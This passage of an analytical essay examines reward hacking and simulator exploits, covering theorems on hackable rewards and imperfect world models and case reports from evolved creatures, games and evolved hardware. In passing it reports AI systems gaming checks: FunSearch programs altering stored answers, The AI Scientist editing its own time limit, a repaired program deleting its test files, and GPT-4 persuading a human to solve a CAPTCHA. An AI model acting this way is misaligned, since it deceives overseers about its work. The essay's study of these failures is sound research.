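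Suppose the designer repairs this bug but leaves another that affects one candidate in a million. The search with 10,000 candidates works well again, with an average true value of 3.8. The new bug is as likely to be picked as the one-in-a-million exploit in the earlier example, so the search becomes unreliable at about a million candidates. At ten million, its average true value falls back to 1.5, compared with about 5.3 for a bug-free search. In this example, making bugs a thousand times rarer lets the designer search about a thousand times as many candidates before the search becomes unreliable again. Defenders of the systematic view can point out that the search still fails eventually. Defenders of the sloppy-implementation view can point out that, after a few rounds of repair, the designer may never run a search large enough to fail.

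If the bug is worth only 2 points instead of 100, the best honest candidate beats it more often than not in a search of 10,000, but the bug usually wins in a search of a million. Honest improvements become scarce near the top of a bell curve, so a small unfair advantage counts for more there. If excellent honest solutions were less scarce, they could keep winning. Kwa and colleagues' first theorem gives a similar result. When V has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error, strong selection favours true value and leaves the error at its ordinary level.

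The example also shows why the limits in these results need careful reading. Its error can never exceed 100, so a high enough score requires a high V, and the search succeeds in the mathematical limit. But a candidate without the bug reaches a score of 100 only about once in 10²¹⁷⁴ draws, so the outcome of any random search that anyone could run depends on how often the bug occurs rather than on the limit.

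A bound on the score's error that holds for every candidate would solve the problem. If no score is wrong by more than b, the chosen candidate is at most 2b worse than the best candidate the search examined, no matter how many it examined. The chosen candidate's true value is at least its score minus b. Its score is at least the best candidate's score, and the best candidate's score is at least that candidate's true value minus b. This is why the tiny error in Garrabrant's random-number example changes which end of the range a strong search picks, but leaves its pick only 0.002 farther from the target.

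This is the best mathematical support for the sloppy-implementation view. If engineers can keep a simulator's error small everywhere, optimizing harder cannot turn it into a large loss. But ordinary tests don't establish such a bound, because they measure the error on typical candidates. In the rare-bug example, the score is exact for 99.9 per cent of candidates.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied when a score can be wrong without being misleading. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* defines reward hacking as a reversal in how two reward functions rank two policies, and calls the reward functions *hackable* if any such reversal exists. If none exists, improving the policy on one reward can never make it worse on the other.

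They illustrate this with a cleaning robot and three rooms that matter equally to its owner. If the robot gets credit for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, its reward is incomplete but harmless, because any plan that earns more credit cleans at least as many rooms. If it gets credit only for the attic, the reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more credit than cleaning the other two rooms, even though fewer rooms get cleaned. Roughly, a designer can safely leave out details if together they matter less than any one detail that remains.

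That escape works only because the robot has eight possible plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that it fails on any set of policies that contains an *open subset*, meaning a region where the probability of every action can be changed slightly, in any direction, and the result is still a policy in the set. On such a set, two reward functions that never rank two policies in opposite orders must rank all policies identically, unless one of the functions is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

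The proof relies on a policy's value being a sum over situations and actions. Each term is the reward for taking an action in a situation, multiplied by the number of times the policy is expected to do so, with later visits counting for less. Each policy can therefore be treated as a point whose coordinates are these visit counts. For each reward function, value rises fastest in one direction, which is the same at every point. If that direction differs between two reward functions, then from any point with room on all sides, some small step raises value under one and lowers it under the other.

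Skalse and colleagues caution that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Their definition is symmetric, so it also counts policies that score badly but have very good results, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. An optimizer is very unlikely to find such a policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, calls unhackability clearly too restrictive a standard, because only a copy of the true reward, up to scaling, can meet it.

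### Why any imperfect model misranks something

Skalse and colleagues' theorem is about badly chosen rewards. For a gap beneath an abstraction, the reward is right and the simulator is wrong about what happens next. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem to this case. Let J₁(π) be the value of a policy π in the true environment and J₂(π) its value in the model. The paper defines a *value inversion* as a pair of policies π and π′ with

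J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π′) > J₂(π).

It calls two models *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order. Its main theorem states that on any set of policies containing an open subset, any two nontrivial models that are not equivalent must have a value inversion.

A change in the rules of the environment changes the visit counts themselves, so the picture of points and directions no longer works. The new proof compares slopes instead. At any policy, there is a direction of small adjustment to the action probabilities that raises J₁ fastest, and a direction that raises J₂ fastest. If these directions differ anywhere in the open subset, some adjustment raises one value and lowers the other, and the policies just before and after it form an inversion. If the directions are the same throughout the subset, the two models must agree everywhere, because a policy's value is a ratio of two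 polynomials in its action probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere else.

The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, meaning all those within any fixed distance of the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic. It doesn't strictly cover the finite set of policies a computer can store, but a fine enough selection will still include inverted pairs, because policies very close to an inverted pair are inverted too.

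Modelling errors may be unable to change the ranking of a small set of policies. The paper describes a task with two situations and three policies. One policy always earns the reward, one never does, and one earns it in only one situation. Every possible model ranks these three correctly, so no modelling error in that task could mislead a planner that considers only them. That is good for a designer, but the paper presents the example as a setback because it rules out a general guarantee that models can differ in their rankings without reversing the order of any two policies.

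The theorem shows that a carefully built but imperfect model will still misrank some policies, unless its errors leave the whole order unchanged. This isn't enough to support the systematic view, because a misranking may not affect which policy the optimizer chooses. If a simulator wrongly ranks the second-best policy below the third-best but correctly puts the best one first, a strong optimizer will choose the best policy and the inversion will never matter. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the inversions are. The proof finds them between neighbouring policies, so the difference could be a trillionth of a point. A model with an error in its fifteenth decimal place and a model that lets robots walk through walls both count as exploitable. Experiments with learned models can test whether harmful inversions actually affect the policies that optimizers choose.

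### How far ahead a planner can safely look

To deal with size, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance ε. It ignores an inversion unless the true environment and the model each prefer their own favourite by more than ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and a discount factor γ makes a reward k steps ahead count for γᵏ as much as an immediate one. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead the planner cares about. The model's error δ is the largest share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states, in whichever situation and action it predicts worst. No inversion larger than ε can occur as long as the effective horizon is at most

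H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With a tolerance of 0.1, H is about 3.7 steps when the model error is 0.01 and about 32 steps when it is 0.0001. Making the model a hundred times as accurate therefore lets a planner look less than nine times as far ahead. For a robot that chooses an action 50 times a second, 32 steps is about two thirds of a second. A simpler, slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), which gives limits of 3.2 and 31.6 steps.

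These horizons are short partly because the tolerance stays fixed while the total reward grows with the horizon. With a horizon of 32, a tolerance of 0.1 is only about 0.3 per cent of the highest possible total. If a designer accepts inversions of up to 10 per cent of the highest possible total for the horizon, the same mathematics allows horizons of about 12 steps at an error of 0.01 and about 1,100 steps at an error of 0.0001.

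The formula is exact for the worst case, which the paper constructs with two actions and two situations. One situation pays 1 point per step, and the other is a trap that pays nothing and has no way out. In reality, one action is safe and the other leads to the trap with probability δ. The model swaps the two actions. With an error of 0.01 and an effective horizon of 100, the policy that is best in the model earns about 50 points in reality, while the other earns 100. A 1 per cent error can therefore halve the reward if it recurs at every step and affects the choice that matters. Errors scattered at random through a simulator would usually reduce the reward much less.

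The calculation behind the formula also limits how much a strong optimizer can lose. With an error of 0.0001 and a horizon of 32, the model's estimate of any policy's value is off by at most about 0.1. By the same reasoning as for scores that are never wrong by more than b, the policy with the highest estimated value earns at most about 0.2 less than the best available policy, out of a possible 32, however hard the planner searches.

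This guarantee is almost useless for a simulator with a bug, because δ measures the worst error anywhere. If the simulator assigns probability 1 to the wrong next state in even one situation, δ equals 1, and with a tolerance of 0.1 the safe horizon drops to 1.1 steps. This holds even if the simulator is perfect everywhere else and the planner never encounters the bug. Small numerical errors can have the same effect. If a simulator without randomness rounds a position to the wrong neighbouring value, the formula treats the predicted next state as completely wrong. A pessimistic planner tries to avoid situations where its model may be wrong, so that only errors in the situations it visits matter.

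## Case reports from physics simulators and video games

Researchers have reported optimizers exploiting simulators and games since the 1990s. In most of the well-known cases, they were working on something else when they noticed an implausibly good result and looked for the reason. Some exploits depended on a coding error, and others on an approximation the designers had chosen deliberately, a mismatch between two programs that each worked, or an oddity in an old game. If the sloppy-implementation view is right, a careful engineer could have avoided most of these exploits.

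### Approximations outside their range

Karl Sims's virtual creatures, published in 1994, were assemblies of blocks with simulated muscles and small networks to control them. The bodies and the networks both evolved. Each creature spent about ten seconds in a simulated world, and those that moved fastest had offspring. Sims assumed that the swimmers' bodies would obey ordinary mechanics. Lehman and colleagues report that the simulator at first calculated motion by Euler's method, which divides time into short steps and treats each part's speed and acceleration as constant within a step. The method works well for typical movements, but errors build up when a part moves back and forth quickly.

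A weight bouncing on a spring without friction shows how steeply the errors can grow. In reality its energy stays constant. Euler's method multiplies the energy at every step by

1 + (2πfh)²,

where f is the number of bounces per second and h is the length of a step in seconds. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 4 per cent in energy each second. A weight that bounces ten times a second ends each second with about 51 times the energy it started with.

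Evolution favoured creatures that twitched small body parts very quickly, and the energy they gained from the simulator's numerical errors pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds. A search can exploit this kind of error gradually, because a slightly quicker twitch brings slightly more energy. Sims's published system uses a more accurate integration method, which estimates its own error and shortens the time steps when necessary.

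Sims's results don't fully support his conclusion that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that let energy leak in, and even rounding errors. The improved simulator still rounded its numbers, yet Lehman and colleagues describe the later creatures as obeying the laws of physics. Presumably, exploiting the remaining errors helped the creatures less than swimming well did. Other researchers later repeated the work on ordinary PCs with ready-made physics engines, and *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* describes deficiencies in those engines too.

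Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells in a simulator that used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. This saved computation, and they assumed that smaller robots needed less precise simulation. Evolution then produced robots with only a few cells. During a long step, a robot's lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected this with an upward force, which made the robot vibrate and drift along. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size and changed how the time step was calculated. Their mistake was to let a robot's design determine the accuracy of its simulation, which allowed the search to choose that accuracy.

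William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a model of the forces between the atoms, which Lehman and colleagues call well vetted. The search put all the atoms at the same point, where the model gave them a very low energy. The physicists patched the model, but the next result broke a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration, so it is unknown how many more flaws the search would have found. This case favours the systematic view more than Sims's does, because experts had checked the model beforehand. But they had presumably checked it only on arrangements a physicist would consider, which don't include atoms on top of one another.

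The longest series of exploits comes from OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, which Dharna and colleagues retell from the researchers' accounts. Two teams of agents played in MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used in robotics research. The first playground had no edges, so the hiders, who had a head start, picked up a movable wall and ran backwards indefinitely, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the playground and penalized agents for leaving it. This first exploit hardly counts as a gap in the physics, since running away would also work on a real field without edges.

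Play then developed as the researchers had hoped. The hiders blocked doorways with boxes, and the seekers used ramps to get over walls. Later, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This "box surfing" was possible because agents moved by applying a force to their own bodies, and the simulator let them do so even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it would go through the wall, where the seekers could no longer use it. This exploit involved the boundary walls that the researchers had added to stop the first one.

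The three faults were a missing rule, a simplified way of moving and a weakness in how the engine handled contact. They had little in common, although Dharna and colleagues present the case as agents repeatedly finding new exploits. Competition also raised the pressure as training went on, because a team that fell behind needed a new way to win. Dharna and colleagues mention a repair only for the first exploit, so the case can't show whether further repairs would have made exploits harder to find.

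### Coding errors

Sims's simulator also had a bug in its collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the code threw it into the air. Creatures evolved to exploit this while Sims was selecting for jumping, and he fixed the bug. The wall-climbing robots that CSET lists come from NERO, a video game in which players train robots to navigate around obstacles. The robots evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up vertical walls by exploiting a little-known bug in Torque, the game's commercial engine. NERO's developers fixed the problem, and the robots went back to walking around walls. The developers had not written the faulty code, so programming more carefully would not have prevented the bug.

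The most puzzling of the early cases is Robert Feldt's attempt to evolve a program to control a system that catches landing aircraft with a cable. The program set the brake pressure after every 10 metres of cable. It had to stop the aircraft within 335 metres without overloading the cable or the aircraft's hook, or subjecting the pilot to more than 2.8 g. Lehman and colleagues, who include Feldt, report that evolution almost immediately produced programs that seemed nearly perfect, even with heavy bombers.

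When a program braked hard enough, the calculated force on the hook became too large for the simulator's number format and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot, though the landing would have destroyed both. Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point numbers become infinite when they overflow, rather than rolling over as whole numbers do. Their explanation therefore probably leaves out a step, such as a conversion from one format to the other.

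*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes the experiment somewhat differently from Lehman and colleagues. The aircraft lands on a runway rather than an aircraft carrier. Feldt had translated the simulator from C into Java, and colleagues had used the original in other research. It is unclear whether the overflow was in the original or came in with the translation. Feldt did warn, in general terms, that the evaluation software must be free from errors because it is used to judge every program and is therefore a single point of failure.

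Lehman and colleagues credit the exploit with inspiring the idea of using evolution to find bugs and clarify requirements. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, proposed evolving programs at the start of a project to learn which inputs are difficult and which requirements conflict.

### Where two programs meet

StarCraft II agents left the "field of control", so the game's built-in AI fought for them. This exploited a mismatch between the game and the learning software, though each worked as intended. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising and the team thought training was going to plan. The researchers discovered the trick only when they looked at the battles.

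Dharna and colleagues say this exploit appeared after the researchers had patched an earlier one. In the earlier case, agents were rewarded for damaging enemy units, and they let the shields that some units had recharge so that they could damage them again. Foerster, however, places the boundary exploit in the first experiments, which did not use extra rewards of that kind, so it is doubtful that patching the shield exploit led the agents to the boundary exploit.

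The Minecraft and NetHack agents also gained rewards from a mismatch of this kind, because the reward programs counted phantom tools and a disguised monster that the games did not treat as real. Lehman and colleagues describe an even simpler example from automated program repair, in which evolution edits faulty software until it passes a set of tests. The tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and because there was nothing left to compare, the test software gave perfect scores to that program and all the others.

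### A quirk in an old game

Q\*bert is a 1980s arcade game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. In 2018, Patryk Chrabaszcz and colleagues at the University of Freiburg used the Atari version to test evolution strategies, a method that tries many slightly altered copies of a neural network and moves towards the ones that score best. They assumed that a high score meant good play. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz, describe two bugs that the method exploited.

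The first bug was already known. The player jumps off the pyramid to lure an enemy after it and collects points for killing the enemy, but the game doesn't always deduct a life for the player's fall. The agent repeated this until the game ended at the researchers' limit of 100,000 frames, or about 28 minutes of play. The second bug was new. After the agent finished the first level in a particular sequence, the game failed to advance. The platforms blinked, and the agent collected points by moving around apparently at random. This raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million, although the game's counter resets to zero after 99,999 and did so many times.

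People had played Q\*bert for decades without exposing the second bug, perhaps because they had little reason to try the sequence of moves that triggers it. Even the original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about it. The method that found it was simple, and more elaborate algorithms had played the same game without reaching such scores. The case therefore shows that a search can find what people overlook, but not that stronger searches are more likely to do so.

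The Freiburg team did not need to repair the game, since they were testing a learning method. Krakovna and colleagues point out that in such tests it doesn't matter whether the agent uses a loophole, and that finding one is even a good sign. The loophole does matter to anyone who takes the score as a measure of how well the program plays Q\*bert.

### Would ordinary care have been enough?

In hindsight, an engineer could have blocked nearly all of these exploits with a fairly simple precaution.

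| Case | Kind of gap | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Twitching swimmers | Known approximation | Use a method that checks its own error |
| Vibrating soft robots | Known approximation | Keep the time step independent of the robot's design |
| Carbon atoms at one point | Known approximation | Reject arrangements for which nobody has checked the model |
| Box surfing | Known approximation | Let agents push only when they touch the ground |
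| Ramps pushed through walls | Known approximation | Use shorter time steps or thicker walls |
| Self-collision jumps | Coding error | Check that collisions add no energy |
| Robots climbing walls | Coding error in a bought engine | Test the engine with unusual movements |
| Aircraft brake | Coding error | Limit the pressure to what real brakes can produce |
| StarCraft II boundary | Wrapper boundary | Switch off the built-in AI |
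| Q\*bert points | Quirk of the original game | None that was practical beforehand |

Some of these precautions don't require knowing the exploit in advance. A simulator could check, for example, that a creature's energy never rises by more than its muscles have supplied. This check would have exposed the twitching swimmers, the self-collision jumps and the vibrating robots. Limits on the size of numbers are also routine. To this extent, the cases support the sloppy-implementation view.

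Other precautions are obvious only to someone who already knows what went wrong. Nobody would switch off StarCraft's built-in AI unless they already knew that it could take over the agents' units. The aircraft simulator had served other researchers, Torque was a commercial product and physicists had vetted the carbon model. Each was apparently good enough for its earlier users, so calling all of the implementations careless is unfair. But none of the cases involves software designed specifically to withstand a strong search, so they can't show whether a strong search would still succeed against such software.

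### From many cases to "commonplace"

The three collections that have done most to spread these stories all include claims about frequency. Krakovna and colleagues call specification gaming common and cite the roughly 60 examples they had gathered by 2020. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. Dharna and colleagues write that their 26 anecdotes show unexpected behaviour to be "commonplace in modern AI". These claims may well be true, but none of the collections includes a count of uneventful runs, which is needed to estimate frequency.

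The 90 submissions to Lehman and colleagues, for example, came from an appeal on mailing lists. If the people on those lists had run 1,000 experiments between them, that would be one story for every 11 experiments, compared with one for every 1,100 if they had run 100,000. The submissions also included pleasant surprises, such as elegant solutions that nobody had expected. Lehman and colleagues suggest that a future survey could measure how often researchers are surprised.

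Selective publication can also hide exploits. Lehman and colleagues explain that a researcher who finds a bug usually fixes it, reruns the experiment and publishes only the final results. Some cases are shared as entertainment. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims links to a video of "bloopers" in which the creatures found unexpected ways to cheat. The published cases could therefore be a small fraction of those that occurred, and the true rate could be higher or lower than the collections suggest.

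Many of the entries don't involve a gap. Of the four real examples that Krakovna and colleagues explain in detail, three concern the reward or the people judging the agent, and only the sliding walker depends on a simulator bug. Lehman and colleagues say that badly chosen scores are probably the most common source of surprise in their field. One simulator bug they report made the task harder by disabling a robot arm's main motor, but evolution still reached the target by whipping the arm's elbow around until the whole robot turned.

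Dharna and colleagues place only six of their anecdotes under weaknesses in the environment, and two of those are doubtful. In one, researchers removed the rule that ended a trial when a simulated humanoid fell over, and the humanoid learned to slide along on its hips. Nothing suggests that this odd movement relied on faulty physics. In the other, the language model GPT-4 persuaded a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website, after researchers had suggested hiring someone. The remaining four involve hide-and-seek, StarCraft, the learned imitation of Doom, and a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

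However, the collection lists several gaps under other headings. Besides the Minecraft and NetHack cases, these include two in research systems. Some programs written by a system called FunSearch altered the stored answer that the researchers used to check them, and an automated researcher called The AI Scientist edited its own time limit. That makes at least eight gaps among the 26 anecdotes, which is enough to show that the problem recurs but not to estimate its rate.

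The three collections also provide less independent support than their combined length suggests. DeepMind's list drew on earlier lists, and Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped write both the 2018 and 2026 papers. Victoria Krakovna co-wrote the DeepMind article and the 2026 paper, which both include the looping boat and a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. But the 2026 paper is better evidence than a list of famous stories, because 16 of its anecdotes are new accounts from the scientists involved and it mostly leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

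Dharna and colleagues also note that different algorithms have produced similar solutions. Sims's creatures evolved tall bodies that fell over to gain speed, and reinforcement learning later produced similar bodies in another simulator. The hip-sliding humanoid resembles an earlier six-legged robot that evolved to walk on its elbows. The researchers reasonably take these similarities as evidence that reward hacking isn't limited to one kind of algorithm. But falling over and walking on elbows are also possible in the real world, so the examples don't show that different optimizers find the same kinds of gap, only that they find the same unexpected solutions.

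The cases that do involve gaps come from both evolution and reinforcement learning, and from home-made simulators, commercial engines and a popular research engine, so they are hard to blame on two or three bad programs. But both views predict a long list of exploits if enough people run enough experiments.

Feldt's 1998 paper reports 80 runs of evolution on the aircraft brake, each with 1,000 programs in each of 200 generations, or about 16 million evaluations in all. Feldt then tested the best program from each run on 10,000 simulated landings. On average these programs failed 13 per cent of the landings, and the best of them failed 392. The overflow exploit had produced nearly perfect scores, so it had presumably gone by then, and no other exploit with as large an effect had replaced it. Still, finding none in 80 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 3.7 per cent per run, at the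 95 per cent confidence level, and an exploit that raised a program's score only slightly could have gone unnoticed.

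## Experiments on physical chips

In the cases from simulators and games, the lower layer was software, so a critic could usually blame a programmer, which is harder when the lower layer is silicon. In the 1990s, engineers began using evolutionary algorithms to configure real electronic chips, and scored each circuit by measuring what it did. The abstraction in these experiments was digital logic, in which every signal is either 0 or 1, but voltages in the silicon vary continuously, and neighbouring parts can affect one another without a wire between them.

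### Telling two tones apart without a clock

In the best-known of these experiments, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one (*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, 1996). He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose functions and wiring a computer can change by writing to its memory. The chip had 64 rows of 64 cells, and each cell could combine its inputs by a simple logical rule, such as AND, and pass signals to its four neighbours. Thompson evolved only a 10 by 10 corner, using a string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, to set what each cell did and where its inputs came from.

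The circuit received a square wave, which jumps back and forth between two voltages, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz (1,000 or 10,000 cycles a second). Its output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, because the circuit could have counted ticks during each cycle, but Thompson provided no clock and no timing components outside the chip. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower wave lasts a million nanoseconds. Many people thought 100 such cells could not tell the two frequencies apart.

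The algorithm began with 50 random strings. In each generation it kept the best one unchanged and bred the other 49 from high-scoring parents, with an average of 2.7 random bit changes in each. To score a circuit, the equipment loaded it onto the chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, five at each frequency, and measured the average output voltage during each tone. The score was essentially the difference between the averages for the two frequencies. The run of 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 tests, took two to three weeks.

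The measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so a circuit that passed its input directly to its output got a little credit, and the search got stuck on such circuits. Thompson fixed this by scaling the readings for the two tones with constants that differ by about 0.7 per cent.

No circuit in the first generation could do the task. The best one produced a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output. By generation 650, the best circuit's output stayed high for the 1 kHz tone apart from occasional dips, but it still copied the 10 kHz tone. Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, which displays how a voltage changes over time. The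 last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100.

The strange waveforms appeared because the cells were not acting as logic gates. A gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that its output usually reaches one of two extremes, which engineers read as 0 or 1. If the output feeds back into the input before settling, the gate can behave like an ordinary amplifier instead. The score depended only on the output voltage, so using the gates as their makers intended did not in itself raise a circuit's score.

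### Cells that mattered without being connected

Thompson then worked out which cells the final circuit needed. Only about half of the cells and wires lay on a path to the output. A program picked cells at random, held each one's output constant, and kept the change if the score did not fall. This test missed small effects, so Thompson checked some cells by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes. These tests left 32 cells that the circuit needed.

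Some of the 32 cells had no path to the output. Fixing the value of one of these in the top left corner caused only occasional stray pulses or a short delay. But fixing one in the bottom right corner made the circuit much worse, even though its result was not used. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields. On a logic diagram, an unconnected cell cannot influence the output, so the circuit depended on something the abstraction leaves out.

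### How badly the circuit travelled

Thompson's measurements show that moving the circuit off the patch of silicon where it evolved had a milder effect than the complete failure often reported. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, a report from the same university, states that the circuit "failed to work" on another chip or on another area of the same chip.

During evolution, the chip's case was at about 31°C, give or take 5 degrees, and the final circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Thompson also heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. In both cases the output was right most of the time, but for one of the tones it briefly jumped to the wrong level. At the normal temperature, the circuit also handled frequencies not used during its evolution, giving a steady output for everything above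 4.5 kHz and the opposite steady output for everything below 1.6 kHz.

To test how much the circuit depended on its particular piece of silicon, Thompson loaded the final population of 50 circuits into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had scored best in the original region scored about 7 per cent lower in the new one. Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing, evolution had restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit also scored lower, but another worked perfectly.

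In a later test on a second, nominally identical chip, the circuit also performed worse but did not fail completely. An engineer who moved the circuit to expose an exploit might therefore have seen only a 7 per cent drop, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between components.

### What the circuit was doing

Thompson and Paul Layzell published an analysis of the circuit in 1999. They found that the length of each high pulse in the input determined the output. These pulses last 50 microseconds in a 10 kHz wave and 500 microseconds in a 1 kHz wave. The output changed only when a pulse ended, and it settled within 200 nanoseconds. The circuit also responded correctly to a single pulse, although it had not been selected for this.

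The circuit had no obvious way to measure the length of a pulse. Within 20 nanoseconds of the start of a pulse, its gates settled at fixed values and stayed there until the input fell. Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level. They routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time, and saw no changes. They also built a detector on the chip for pulses too brief to observe from outside, and it found none. They ruled out several explanations, including two fast oscillations drifting in and out of step, gates hovering between 0 and 1, and heat from the circuit itself. Their best guess was that a small, unintended capacitance somewhere in the chip slowly charged or discharged during each pulse, but they couldn't confirm it.

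Thompson and Layzell could explain what happened after the input fell. One part of the circuit began to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds depended on how long the pulse had lasted. Two other parts turned this brief difference into a steady output. The delays on the wires between the parts had to be just right, and the unconnected cells all lay on or beside those wires. Varying the delays in a simulation had an effect similar to disturbing those cells. The influence of the unconnected cells, the circuit's most famous feature, was therefore probably a matter of fine-tuning the delays. The deeper mystery was how the circuit timed the pulse, which neither their simulation nor a copy they built from separate chips reproduced.

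They also went back through the evolutionary run to the first circuit that responded to frequency. Its immediate ancestor had shown no such response, yet the two had identical logic diagrams. The mutations had changed only details that should not matter, such as which neighbour supplied an input that a cell ignored. This is the strongest evidence in the experiment that the search used a gap, because the circuits' digital logic cannot explain why they behaved differently.

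### An oscillator that became a radio

Layzell built a board for evolving circuits from individual transistors, with a grid of electronic switches that could connect the components in almost any combination. One of the first tasks was to evolve a NOT gate, whose output is high when its input is low, and vice versa. After more than 2,000 generations a nearly perfect gate appeared, but it did not use the board's 0-volt line, which such a circuit normally needs to complete its path for current. Layzell discovered that the current was flowing through the oscilloscope used to watch the output, and the gate stopped working when the oscilloscope was unplugged.

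This gate relied on an oscilloscope that nobody had thought of as part of the circuit. A simulation reproduced the gate once it included the oscilloscope as a resistance. The gate didn't rely on quirks of particular components, since it scored almost the same when Layzell swapped the transistors for others. In a later run with ten transistors, evolution produced a NOT gate that didn't need the oscilloscope.

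Layzell also tried to evolve an oscillator that produced a steady 25 kHz signal, again from ten transistors. Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, but none was available here. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell (2002) explain that the score rewarded a strong output and a steady frequency close to the target. The equipment took 20 readings over 2 milliseconds, the length of 50 cycles of the intended signal. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency.

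Some other circuits scored well, but the oscilloscope showed weak signals whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were using the copper tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The waves were apparently stable enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone's hand came close. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Layzell recalled reacting with "a mixture of respect and humor", as one might to a child who solves a common problem in an original way.

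The result was partly due to a flaw in the reward, which gave credit for a strong output even if it was noise. A longer measurement would probably have shown that the frequency fluctuated. But the circuits also exploited a gap in the designer's model of the board, which treated it as isolated from its surroundings. If it had been isolated, there would have been no radio waves to amplify.

Even the successful oscillators depended on details the designer had not considered. When Layzell replaced their transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30 per cent. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance he expected in the circuit did not oscillate. Some oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was unplugged, even though the laboratory had good power supplies and filtered its mains electricity. Reloading such a circuit restarted it,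 whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in their original order. None of this showed in the score, so a list of successful runs would have hidden most of the cases in which a circuit relied on its surroundings.

Bird and Layzell argue that a physical circuit can develop a new sense, such as the ability to detect radio waves, if its components have no fixed roles and respond to many kinds of influence. They think this is practically impossible in a simulation, because the programmer has to decide in advance which influences can affect which parts. That is a reason to expect more gaps in hardware than in software. But simulations can have gaps too, since Sims's twitching swimmers gained energy from a source Sims had not deliberately included.

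They also describe an older device that met their three conditions. In 1958, the cybernetician Gordon Pask passed current between platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, and threads of iron grew along the paths that carried the most current. Pask increased the current whenever the device did what he wanted, and in about half a day it learned to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Nobody had specified what the threads should do, so there was no abstraction to break. But the device suggests that systems other than computer chips can also use whatever physical effects are available.

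### Repeats on other chips

Other laboratories have obtained results like Thompson's. In *Evolution in Materio*, Harding, Miller and Rietman describe an oscillator that Huelsbergen and colleagues evolved on an FPGA in 1998. Its output was a sawtooth wave between about 1.5 and 3.8 volts, with random spikes above 5 volts, where a digital circuit should produce a square wave. The frequency was slightly different on another chip of the same type. Harding and colleagues also report a circuit that was evolved in the liquid crystal of an ordinary display to tell tones apart.

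Experiments like Thompson's then became difficult because the manufacturer discontinued the chip. Makers of later FPGAs kept the meaning of the configuration bits secret, so researchers could not tell what they were changing. Programmers eventually worked out the format for a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used this chip to evolve clockless circuits on a block of 96 cells.

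They first loaded the same hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 million cycles a second, a spread of about 6 per cent. The spread came from ordinary variation between chips, not from evolution. A designer who wants an exact frequency uses a clock so that this variation doesn't matter.

Whitley and colleagues then evolved an oscillator that had to produce a chosen number of pulses per second. It got the highest possible score within about 75 generations, but its pulses were irregular, and its frequency was sometimes off by as much as 100 Hz in repeated measurements. The problem was partly another badly chosen reward, because the score counted the pulses in a single second and not how evenly they were spaced.

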